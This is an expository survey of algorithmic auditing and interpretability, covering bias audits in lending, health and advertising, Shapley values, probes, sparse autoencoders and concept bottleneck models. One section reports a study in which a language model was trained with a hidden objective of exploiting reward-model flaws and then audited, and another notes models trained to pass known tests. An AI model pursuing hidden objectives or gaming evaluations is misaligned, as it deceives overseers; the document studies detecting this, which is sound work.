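A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since one group may really be riskier. American lending law allows for this. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the law's disparate-impact doctrine, under which a lender has to justify a practice once someone shows that it falls harder on a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Here the lender would struggle to do so, because the two groups repay equally often. When repayment rates differ, a model generally cannot satisfy all of these standards at once, and the auditor has to decide which errors matter most.

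Regulators can test a system before it makes real decisions. *Big Data and Discrimination* proposes testing lenders' pricing rules this way, in a controlled setting, which would also let regulators compare lenders.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose testing the inputs instead. Their statistical test is meant to detect any input that systematically penalises members of a protected group who are otherwise qualified. The address feature looks likely to fail, since 60% of the good payers in group B are recent movers, compared with 10% in group A. The test suits named features well because the lender can drop or replace one that fails, but it works poorly on embeddings, since rotating them can change which of their numbers correlate with ethnicity.

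### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model used insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, and its developer had excluded race. The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital for the years 2013 to 2015.

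Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model predicted what a patient would cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because they had more difficulty getting care. The score was fairly well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The same kind of test therefore showed a large bias when the researchers used illness as the outcome, but not when they used cost.

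Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try a target that combined cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

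This is strong evidence against relying on a list of inputs, because the inputs were not the source of the fault. It is weaker evidence for testing from outside, because although the scores and health records revealed the disparity, the researchers also needed to know the objective to explain it. A sentence in the documentation saying that the score predicts cost might have warned a specialist, since researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades.

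### Removing gender from Facebook's audience tool

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit over housing ads, the company agreed to offer a restricted version for housing, credit and job ads. This version, Special Ad Audiences, ignores age, gender, postcode, religious and political views and several other profile fields.

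Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They uploaded lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, with a known skew in each list, and showed the same advert for Google search to the audiences that each tool produced. From a list of only women, the ordinary tool's audience for the advert was 96.1% female and the restricted tool's was 91.2%. From a list of only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% male. Age followed much the same pattern.

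Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how far Facebook's estimate of an audience's size fell when they excluded a large list of Black or white voters from North Carolina. The restricted audience built from Black voters contained about 62% of the Black list and 12% of the white list, compared with 61% and 16% for the ordinary tool. Removing the profile fields did not reduce the skew in that run, but over 20 repeats the skew was slightly smaller with the restricted tool. They call the result on race only suggestive, because they did not know the race of most people in the audiences.

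The researchers had no more access than any advertiser. This was enough to show that removing gender barely changed the result, but not to identify which online behaviour had taken its place. They also found a second source of skew, which arises when Facebook decides which members of an audience will see an advert. When they aimed different adverts at the same roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw an advert for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those who saw one for artificial-intelligence jobs were men. An auditor who examined only the inputs of the audience tool would have missed this skew.

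### When a rule requiring simple models is wasteful

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask when a regulator should insist on simple models. In their theory, the lender wants accurate predictions of repayment and the regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. The regulator cannot take in a model with hundreds of inputs, so it has two options:

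- It can allow only a linear formula on a few features, which it controls completely.
- It can allow any model but check a summary of it. To make the summary, the regulator fits a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few features, and it then requires the weights to match values that it has chosen. The lender remains free to decide everything that the summary leaves out.

Let *f* be the lender's ideal predictions, *f*ᴾ the regulator's, *x*₁ the features in the summary and *x*₂ the features in the simple formula. If both sides measure loss by squared error, the regulator does better with the second option exactly when

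min over *β* of E[(*f* − *f*ᴾ − *β*ᵀ*x*₁)²] < min over *β* of E[(*f*ᴾ − *β*ᵀ*x*₂)²]

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that the simple formula misses. Requiring simplicity is therefore wasteful when good predictions need a complex formula and the two parties disagree only a little, or in a way that is easy to summarise. It is the better policy when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple formula loses very little, which Rudin expects for most tables of data. If the two parties agree on everyone's risk and differ only in which populations they care about, the theory gives no reason to require simplicity.

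Blattner and colleagues tested both policies on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables. The complex models were boosted trees, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The approval gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's.

| What the lender may use | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
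|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Linear formula on five features | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Boosted trees, general-purpose summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, summary aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The last row does better than the simple formula on both measures. The regulator builds that summary from the features that best predict who belongs to the minority, rather than those that best predict repayment. However, the restriction removes more than half of the trees' advantage in accuracy. A linear regression on five variables is also a weak baseline, and Rudin or Caruana would presumably have offered an optimised scorecard or an additive model.

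The study supports allowing complex formulas more clearly than it supports allowing inputs that people cannot interpret. The regulator's summary consists of weights on named features, such as a borrower's average credit card limit. A regulator could summarise a model built on embeddings in the same way, but only if someone still recorded the named features for each applicant.

### Missing labels and missing outcomes

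An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to each. American law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for most loans other than mortgages, so auditors usually estimate it from names and addresses. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used such estimates in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* and warned that relying on them may considerably understate racial disparities.

Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 three-year loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. They distrust selection rates, for the reason given above, and also reject a simple comparison of default rates. Even if a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, a group with many people just under that limit will default more often than one whose members are mostly far below it.

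They compared profits instead. If the interest rate on each loan matches its risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore paid too little for the risk they posed, and women paid too much. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but this should have made loans to Black borrowers and men slightly more profitable, not less.

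The platform would not release its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors but raised the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, only from 0.665 to 0.667. A measure of overall accuracy would therefore have given almost no sign of the problem. The correction would be illegal, and it would also have raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had already argued that if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model that knows students' race can learn to adjust for it.

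The audit can't show whether the platform refused the right people, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Among the people the invented lender approved, 90% of group A and 80% of group B repaid. An auditor who had only those records might conclude that the lender had been lenient with group B, even though it had refused 480 people from that group who would have repaid, and only 80 from group A. Models that flag welfare fraud have the same problem, because officials find out whether someone committed fraud only if they investigate that person. Selection rates and paired queries cover the people refused, but they don't show whether the refusals were mistaken.

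Auditors can also see outcomes too late to prevent harm. Blattner and colleagues add that a regulator who looks only at outcomes cannot easily tell a lender's bad choices from bad luck.

### What testing from outside cannot settle

A result about groups doesn't explain an individual decision. A recent mover in group B who learns that the impact ratio is 0.5 has good evidence that something is wrong with the model, but 120 of the 600 people in their position would have defaulted. A paired query is more useful to them because it shows that a longer stay at the same address would have changed the decision.

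Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, doubt that queries alone can support an auditor's conclusions. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and so misses failures on unusual ones. The findings depend on which queries the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also learns little from outputs about which component failed. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access, along with the training data and the developer's own test results.

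The objection about unusual inputs is strongest for large neural networks that accept any text or image. A scorecard with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in only 1,024 ways, and an auditor could test them all. Rodríguez learned a good deal about his COMPAS score from the forms of a few other prisoners. The objection about causes applies more widely, as the health score shows.

Cen and Alur reply that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access could expose trade secrets, but they suggest that auditors could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur consider black-box access only a minimum.

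Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. An auditor with access to the model's internal numbers could train a classifier to detect from them whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence than the conversations could provide that the chatbot does not adapt its answers in this way. This check does not need named inputs, but it does require a way to find out what a learned representation contains.

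## The view that learned representations can be read after training

The individual coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning, but rotating the embedding does not change the positions of films relative to one another, so a direction such as the one from serious dramas to comedies can still mean something. Researchers who want to read an embedding therefore look for such directions and mostly ignore the coordinates.

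Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, explain why such directions should exist. Suppose that 70% of a customer's purchases come from owning a dog and 30% from having a new baby, and that the shop represents the customer by the average embedding of everything they bought. The customer's embedding *u* is then approximately

*u* ≈ 0.7 *d*(dog) + 0.3 *d*(baby)

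where *d*(dog) is the average embedding of the things people buy for dogs, and *d*(baby) is the same for babies. Anyone who can find these two directions can recover the mixture, even though no single number in *u* means "dog". The equation holds only roughly for embeddings from deep networks. But if it holds well enough, an organisation could keep its embeddings and still give auditors something to read.

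### Shapley values

A feature attribution method divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from a formula in game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The auditor supplies the model, one person's inputs and a sample of other people's. The method gives each feature *i* a credit:

*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

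Here *n* is the number of features, and *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have this person's values and the rest vary. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output from adding feature *i*.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that Shapley values match the usual idea of importance in an additive model. They are much less useful when features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, and one person has the values 10 and 0.1, for an output of 1. Fixing either input alone leaves the average output at zero, so each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the second input would raise the output by 10, while adding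 1 to the first would raise it by only 0.1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that attribution methods cannot reliably show how a model would behave if its inputs were different, so they are also a poor guide for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can assign a nonzero value to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero to one that matters.

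Shapley values don't make embeddings readable either. For the user (2, 1) and the film (1, 3) from the earlier example, measured against an average user at zero, the two coordinates receive credits of 2 and 3. After the 90-degree rotation, they receive 3 and 2, though the score is still 5. An auditor can avoid this dependence on rotation by dividing the credit among the user's past film ratings, but that explains a recommendation without showing what the embedding contains.

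### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a named property from an embedding. The auditor supplies a set of embeddings with a label for each, such as whether the user is a woman. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for the formula

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

where *x* is the embedding. This is the logistic regression behind credit scorecards, with embedding coordinates as the inputs. The auditor gets a direction, *w*, and can measure how well it predicts the property for users outside the training sample.

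Rotation doesn't change the score here, because the direction rotates too. If (1, 0) is the direction for "liking for comedy", a user at (2, 1) scores 2. After a 90-degree counterclockwise rotation, the direction is (0, 1) and the user is at (−1, 2), so the score is still 2.

A probe can only find properties that the auditor has thought of and has labels for, which is a serious limit where lenders are not allowed to record race. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the information, but not that the system uses it. If a probe fails, the network may still store the property in a form that a linear formula can't detect.

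A concept activation vector adds a test of whether the system uses the idea. The auditor collects examples of the idea, such as films that people call funny, along with some random films, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The vector *v* points from the random films towards the funny ones, at right angles to the boundary. The auditor then calculates how a small step in that direction would change the model's output *f*:

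sensitivity = ∇*f*(*x*) · *v*

In the film recommender, the sensitivity of a user's predicted rating to moving a film's vector in the "funny" direction *v* is the dot product of the user's vector and *v*. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the user with vector (2, 1) has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Moving a film's vector by 0.1 in that direction would raise that user's predicted rating by 0.2.

*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies these vectors to "soft attributes", which are descriptions that people use differently. Each vector depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. If most of the funny films in the sample are recent, the vector partly tracks release date, and a high sensitivity may only mean that the user likes new films.

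### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a named idea or labels. It learns from a large set of embeddings to rewrite each one as a few active components, using an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

Encoder: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

Decoder: *x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

Loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *zⱼ*

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list *z* is usually much longer than the embedding *x*, but most of its entries are zero for any one user. Each column of *W*ₔ is a direction in the embedding, and *zⱼ* is the amount of direction *j* to add. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so a larger *λ* leaves fewer components active. Some versions keep the *k* largest values and set the others to zero.

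*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on a film recommender, using 2,048 components to reconstruct embeddings of 64 numbers each. With about 102 components active, the reconstruction captured 96% of the variation in the embeddings. With about nine active, it captured 68%, and a standard measure of recommendation quality fell from 0.100 to 0.087.

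The method can also split one idea between several components or find directions that mean nothing. To test it against known answers, Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented customers, each with two to six of 75 habits, such as birdwatching. They trained a recommender on these histories and a sparse autoencoder on the recommender's embeddings. The autoencoder found directions close to those of 73 of the 75 habits. It was less accurate at estimating how much each habit mattered to a particular customer. Its estimates had an average similarity to the true mixture of 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear method. This is a good result, but the invented customers were designed to fit the theory's main assumption.

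### How many components get a usable name

A language model usually names a component by describing what the films or customers that activate it most strongly have in common. Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, report that 93% of active components passed their filter on real shopping data and 65% on film data. A component passed if the language model that named it rated its confidence in the name at 0.6 or higher. When they used a different model on the shopping data, it rated its confidence in nearly every name at about 0.92, and every component passed. The pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the names are right.

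Their second check is more informative. They described a group of customers in ordinary English, picked the components whose names matched the description, and ranked customers by those components. They tested this on two life events that customers had reported in a survey, having a baby and moving house. The top-ranked customers were on average 5.3 times as likely as customers in general to have reported the event. An auditor could use this method to find out whether a shop's embeddings reveal who has just had a baby. An advertiser could use it to find the same customers, and Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge the privacy risk.

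Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, set a stricter standard. A language model used each name to predict whether the component would be active in each of ten new cases, five active and five inactive, and the name passed if at least eight predictions were right. Across four recommenders and four datasets, between 9% and 23% of the distinct names passed. With random guessing, about 5% would pass. When all the results were pooled, about 14% of component names passed, compared with 8% of names for the recommenders' original coordinates. The autoencoders produced far more passing names in total because they had 1,024 components to name, while the recommenders had only 64 coordinates.

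Three experts then gave 100 of the passing names an average of 3.89 out of 4 for relevance. These ratings are reassuring about the names that passed, but they don't cover the much larger number that failed.

Catalogue labels provide a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, found matches for 16 ideas among 22 components of a film recommender, but for only 10 among 70 components of a music recommender. For the film components named "comedy" and "horror", the 50 films that activated each component most strongly all had the matching genre label, compared with 52% for "crime".

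Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, had less success with fashion products. Most of the first 22 of their 50 components got labels as broad as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", from which an auditor of a fashion shop would learn almost nothing.

A good name does not make a learned component a legible feature. A customer can deny having a baby, but can't check whether their value on the "new parent" component should be 0.4 or 1.4.

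### Changing a component to test its name

If a component represents science fiction, increasing it should produce more science fiction recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues tested this for five genres by setting a component to a chosen value and letting the recommender continue from the reconstructed embedding. For all five, the genre's share of the top ten recommendations rose steadily with the value, and large negative values reduced it almost to zero. Moderate changes usually reduced recommendation quality by less than 10%. Raising the "fantasy" component also increased the number of adventure films recommended, as its correlations with genres had suggested.

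The result depends on the recommender. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, named components using tags that viewers had given to films, then blended a chosen component *j* into a user's profile:

new *z* = (1 − *α*) × old *z* + *α* × (component *j* alone)

With the ELSA recommender and an *α* of 0.1, the recommendations moved towards the chosen tag and stayed relevant to the user. With another recommender, MultVAE, choosing the component that best represented each tag failed completely because many tags shared the same component. A different way of matching tags to components worked better, but not as well as on ELSA.

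Alfasi and colleagues multiplied six components associated with women's clothing by 1.5, and the share of women's products in the recommendations rose from 53% to 54%. Halving the components lowered it to 52%. They describe this as a causal effect on gender composition. Both shifts are in the expected direction, but a change of one percentage point among 50 users is very weak evidence, and the causal claim would need a comparison with randomly chosen components.

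Arviv and colleagues changed an item's embedding instead of a user's. They raised one genre component in Bob Dylan's embedding, which moved him into the top 30 recommendations for listeners who mainly preferred metal, pop or electronic music. So changing a component can effectively control recommendations, including for a company that wants to promote something to people who have shown no interest in it.

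### A language model with a planted objective

The best-known trial of these tools in an audit is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

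The three successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. All three had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team can't show how much each kind of access contributed. The training data probably helped a lot, because the researchers had trained the model on texts that described the flaws, and a team could find the objective by coming across those texts. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving auditors deep access, as Casper and colleagues recommend, but weaker evidence that auditors can find a fault by reading representations alone.

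### Objections and replies

Rudin's complaint that an explanation added later may misdescribe the model also applies to the names that a language model gives to components after training. Supporters can reply that researchers can test a component directly by changing it and seeing what the recommender does. The tests on genres suggest that this reply is often right. But each component needs its own test, and a name can predict the main effect of a change while missing others.

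The names given to components can also contain judgements that nobody can check. Kozaczuk and colleagues list "1990s low-quality mainstream comedy" among the components that describe fans of *Jurassic Park*. An auditor could confirm the decade and genre from a catalogue, but not the low quality.

Vančura and Alves (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, avoid part of the problem by training a recommender to use sparse embeddings from the start. The system runs directly on these components, though people still have to name them. The embeddings were up to ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy.

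A second objection is that a sparse autoencoder leaves part of the embedding unexplained. The remainder is often small, at 3% to 8% of the variation in Kozaczuk and colleagues' real datasets, but it can matter a good deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced one music recommender's embeddings with their reconstructions, its ranking quality fell by 24%. Arviv and colleagues reduce such losses by adding a term to the training loss that penalises changes in the recommender's scores:

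average over user–item pairs of (original score − score after reconstruction)²

This made the reconstructed recommendations much more faithful, but giving the term too much weight made the components less coherent.

Even a reconstruction that preserves accuracy may omit what an auditor is looking for. In Coots and colleagues' loan audit, race mattered to the risk estimates but hardly affected overall accuracy. A sparse autoencoder could lose a signal like that and still perform very well on average.

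The most damaging evidence against this view comes from comparisons with simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a language model's internal activations for 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. Adding probes built on sparse autoencoder components to the five ordinary methods they could choose from slightly lowered average performance on new data. The sparse autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the new data differed from the training data.

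Klenitskiy and colleagues found something similar in a recommender. The directions from linear probes had an average correlation of 0.7 with film genres, compared with 0.44 for the best sparse autoencoder components. The two methods changed the recommendations about equally well. The probes were trained with genre labels, so it is fairly impressive that the autoencoder came close without them.

The main reply to the objection is that an auditor can't train a probe for a problem that nobody has thought of. Klenitskiy and colleagues found components for Japanese anime and 1980s films without looking for either. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could also expose misleading patterns and mislabelled data, where they had hoped sparse autoencoders would do better.

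As of November 2026, comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods were still mixed. Kozaczuk and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did better on most measures with shopping data. With film data, clustering users worked about as well for finding an audience, though the sparse autoencoder covered more of the relevant users. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that sparse autoencoders with random, untrained decoders can match fully trained ones on language models. An auditor who wants to know whether an embedding encodes gender, and who has labels for a sample of users, should therefore probably start with a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for and has time to test the names given to the features.

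## Does a named concept carry only what its name says? Concept bottleneck models

Researchers who use probes and sparse autoencoders name a network's representations after training, and the names may be inaccurate. Developers can instead choose the concepts first and train the network to predict them as an intermediate step. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network converts a photograph or an X-ray into values for concepts such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and a simpler model predicts the answer from those values alone. This gives an auditor a short list of named inputs to the simpler model, and the developer can still use a learned model to process the raw image.

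This helps an auditor only if each value represents just the concept it is named after. Since 2021 researchers have shown that a value often contains other information too, and they disagree about whether this is a fault.

### A layer of named values

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the design that most later work follows, although researchers had built similar models for faces and animals in 2009. An encoder *g* turns the input *x* into one number per concept. These numbers form the concept layer, and a label predictor *f* turns them into an answer:

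*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The hats mark predictions. For every training image, people have to supply the right answer *y* and the true value of each concept, *c*. Training then has two losses to reduce. The concept loss measures how far *ĉ* is from *c*, and the task loss measures how far *ŷ* is from *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- *Independent* training fits the encoder to the true concepts and, separately, teaches the label predictor to get from true concepts to answers. The label predictor receives no predicted concepts until the model is in use.
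- *Sequential* training fits the encoder first, then teaches the label predictor using the encoder's predicted values.
- *Joint* training fits both together by minimising task loss + *λ* × concept loss. With *λ* close to zero, the result is an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was to identify which of 200 species each of 11,788 bird photographs showed, using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

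| Training | Wrong bird species | Error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |

These were good results for 2020, because earlier models of this kind had performed much worse than ordinary networks. All three versions also got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. An auditor who knows in advance which concepts matter therefore gets more accurate concept values from a network trained to predict them than from probing an ordinary network afterwards.

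The joint model's advantage on birds is less reassuring because, as Koh and colleagues note, joint training lets the network modify the concepts to improve its answers. The concept labeled "black wings" may then come to represent something slightly different from its name.

### What a value of 0.62 can reveal

Suppose there are four equally common species: crows and grackles, which have black wings, and wrens and sparrows, which don't. The encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.97 for every crow, 0.62 for every grackle, whose glossy feathers look less plainly black, and 0.05 for every wren and sparrow. If values above 0.5 count as "yes", concept accuracy is 100%, but a value of 0.62 also shows that the bird is a grackle.

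Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It takes 2 bits to pick out one of four equally common species. The true concept divides them into two pairs, which supplies 1 bit. The predicted value separates crows from grackles as well, so it supplies ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The extra half bit is leakage. For a predicted concept *Ĉ*, true concept *C* and answer *Y*, leakage about the task means that

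*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives this definition and a matching one for leakage between concepts, where the value for one concept is more informative about another concept than the true label is.

Even a very simple label predictor can exploit the leak. Suppose it calculates these scores and picks the highest:

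- crow: 10 × *ĉ* − 6
- grackle: 4 × *ĉ* − 1
- wren or sparrow: 0

When the value for black wings is 0.97, the crow scores higher than the grackle, 3.7 to 2.9. At 0.62 the grackle scores higher, 1.5 to 0.2. At 0.05 both scores are negative, so the predictor chooses a wren or sparrow. An auditor who read the weights would find nothing odd, since black wings count in favour of both black-winged species. But the predictor chooses a grackle for any value between 0.25 and 0.83.

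The leak also affects corrections. An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one a person supplies. If a birdwatcher looks at the grackle, confirms that its wings are black and changes 0.62 to 1, the crow's score rises to 4 and the grackle's to 3. The model then misidentifies the grackle as a crow, even though the correction was accurate.

### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the knee model's concept layer to a single concept, testing each of the ten in turn. A single concept should predict the grade poorly, and the concepts' true values did, with errors from 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. The value labelled as a single concept therefore carried much of what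 the network had learned about the whole knee. Models trained independently or sequentially did about as badly as the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that provides the design's intended benefits.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the detectors' values classified 69% of digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector's value depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and digits of different shapes lie at different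 distances. The second network learned to use these distances to tell odd from even, although the detectors had been trained without any information about that task.

This is why independent training helps. Its label predictor learns from true yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't learn to use the extra information that predicted values such as 0.62 still contain.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing from the list. In their synthetic data, the right answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated concepts were present, but the model had values for only two of them. The two true values settle the answer when they agree, but leave yes and no equally likely when they differ, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two values also carried information about the missing concept. Adding a third, unnamed value to hold the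 missing concept did not solve the problem, since the extra value did not reliably pick up that concept and the named values still mixed concepts. The label predictor also gave one concept more weight than it had in the true rule, so an auditor who read the weights would have misunderstood the rule.

Rounding every value to yes or no makes crows and grackles indistinguishable again in the bird example, but this remedy works less well with many concepts. Twenty-two yes-or-no values can form more than 4 million patterns, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. Rounding is still a useful test for an auditor, because if it makes a model's answers much worse, the concept list is probably missing something that the unrounded values supply.

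### What the detectors respond to

A concept's value can also be correct but based on the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph affected each concept, and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that a model can predict a concept about a part of the bird, such as bill length, without seeing that part. These findings rest on saliency maps, which Rudin criticises because they don't show how a network uses the regions they highlight. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing methods may be ill-suited to the task.

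The bird labels probably explain this. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having black wings. A network can therefore do well on the concepts by identifying the species and assigning its attributes, which reverses the intended order of reasoning. The knee labels describe individual X-rays, so this shortcut should be less of a problem for them.

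*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* concludes that if concept detectors rely on irrelevant parts of the input, interpreting their values is "vacuous". This goes a little too far, because a network that infers a short bill from the rest of a sparrow will usually be right about the bill. But it will tend to be wrong about the bill of an unusual sparrow, and unusual cases are often the ones where somebody needs to check the reasons for a prediction.

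The concept labels restrict the network to some extent. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new scenes so that each species always appeared against one kind of background during training, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the concept bottleneck models misidentified between 48% and 50%. Several species share each attribute, so the background was a less reliable clue to the attributes than to the species.

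### A penalty for saying too much

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the concept loss trains each value to predict its concept, but no part of the training penalises the value for encoding anything else. In the worst case, the representation of one concept could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

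They add a penalty for the missing half. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises the squared distance from the target:

penalty = *γ* × (value − target)²

In the bird example, this pushes crows and grackles towards the same value. Training also adds random noise to the values, which blurs any small differences that remain. A larger *γ* makes the bottleneck stricter.

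To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes off the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the strictest version of their own model.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest | Right answers, ordinary | Right answers, strictest |
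|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

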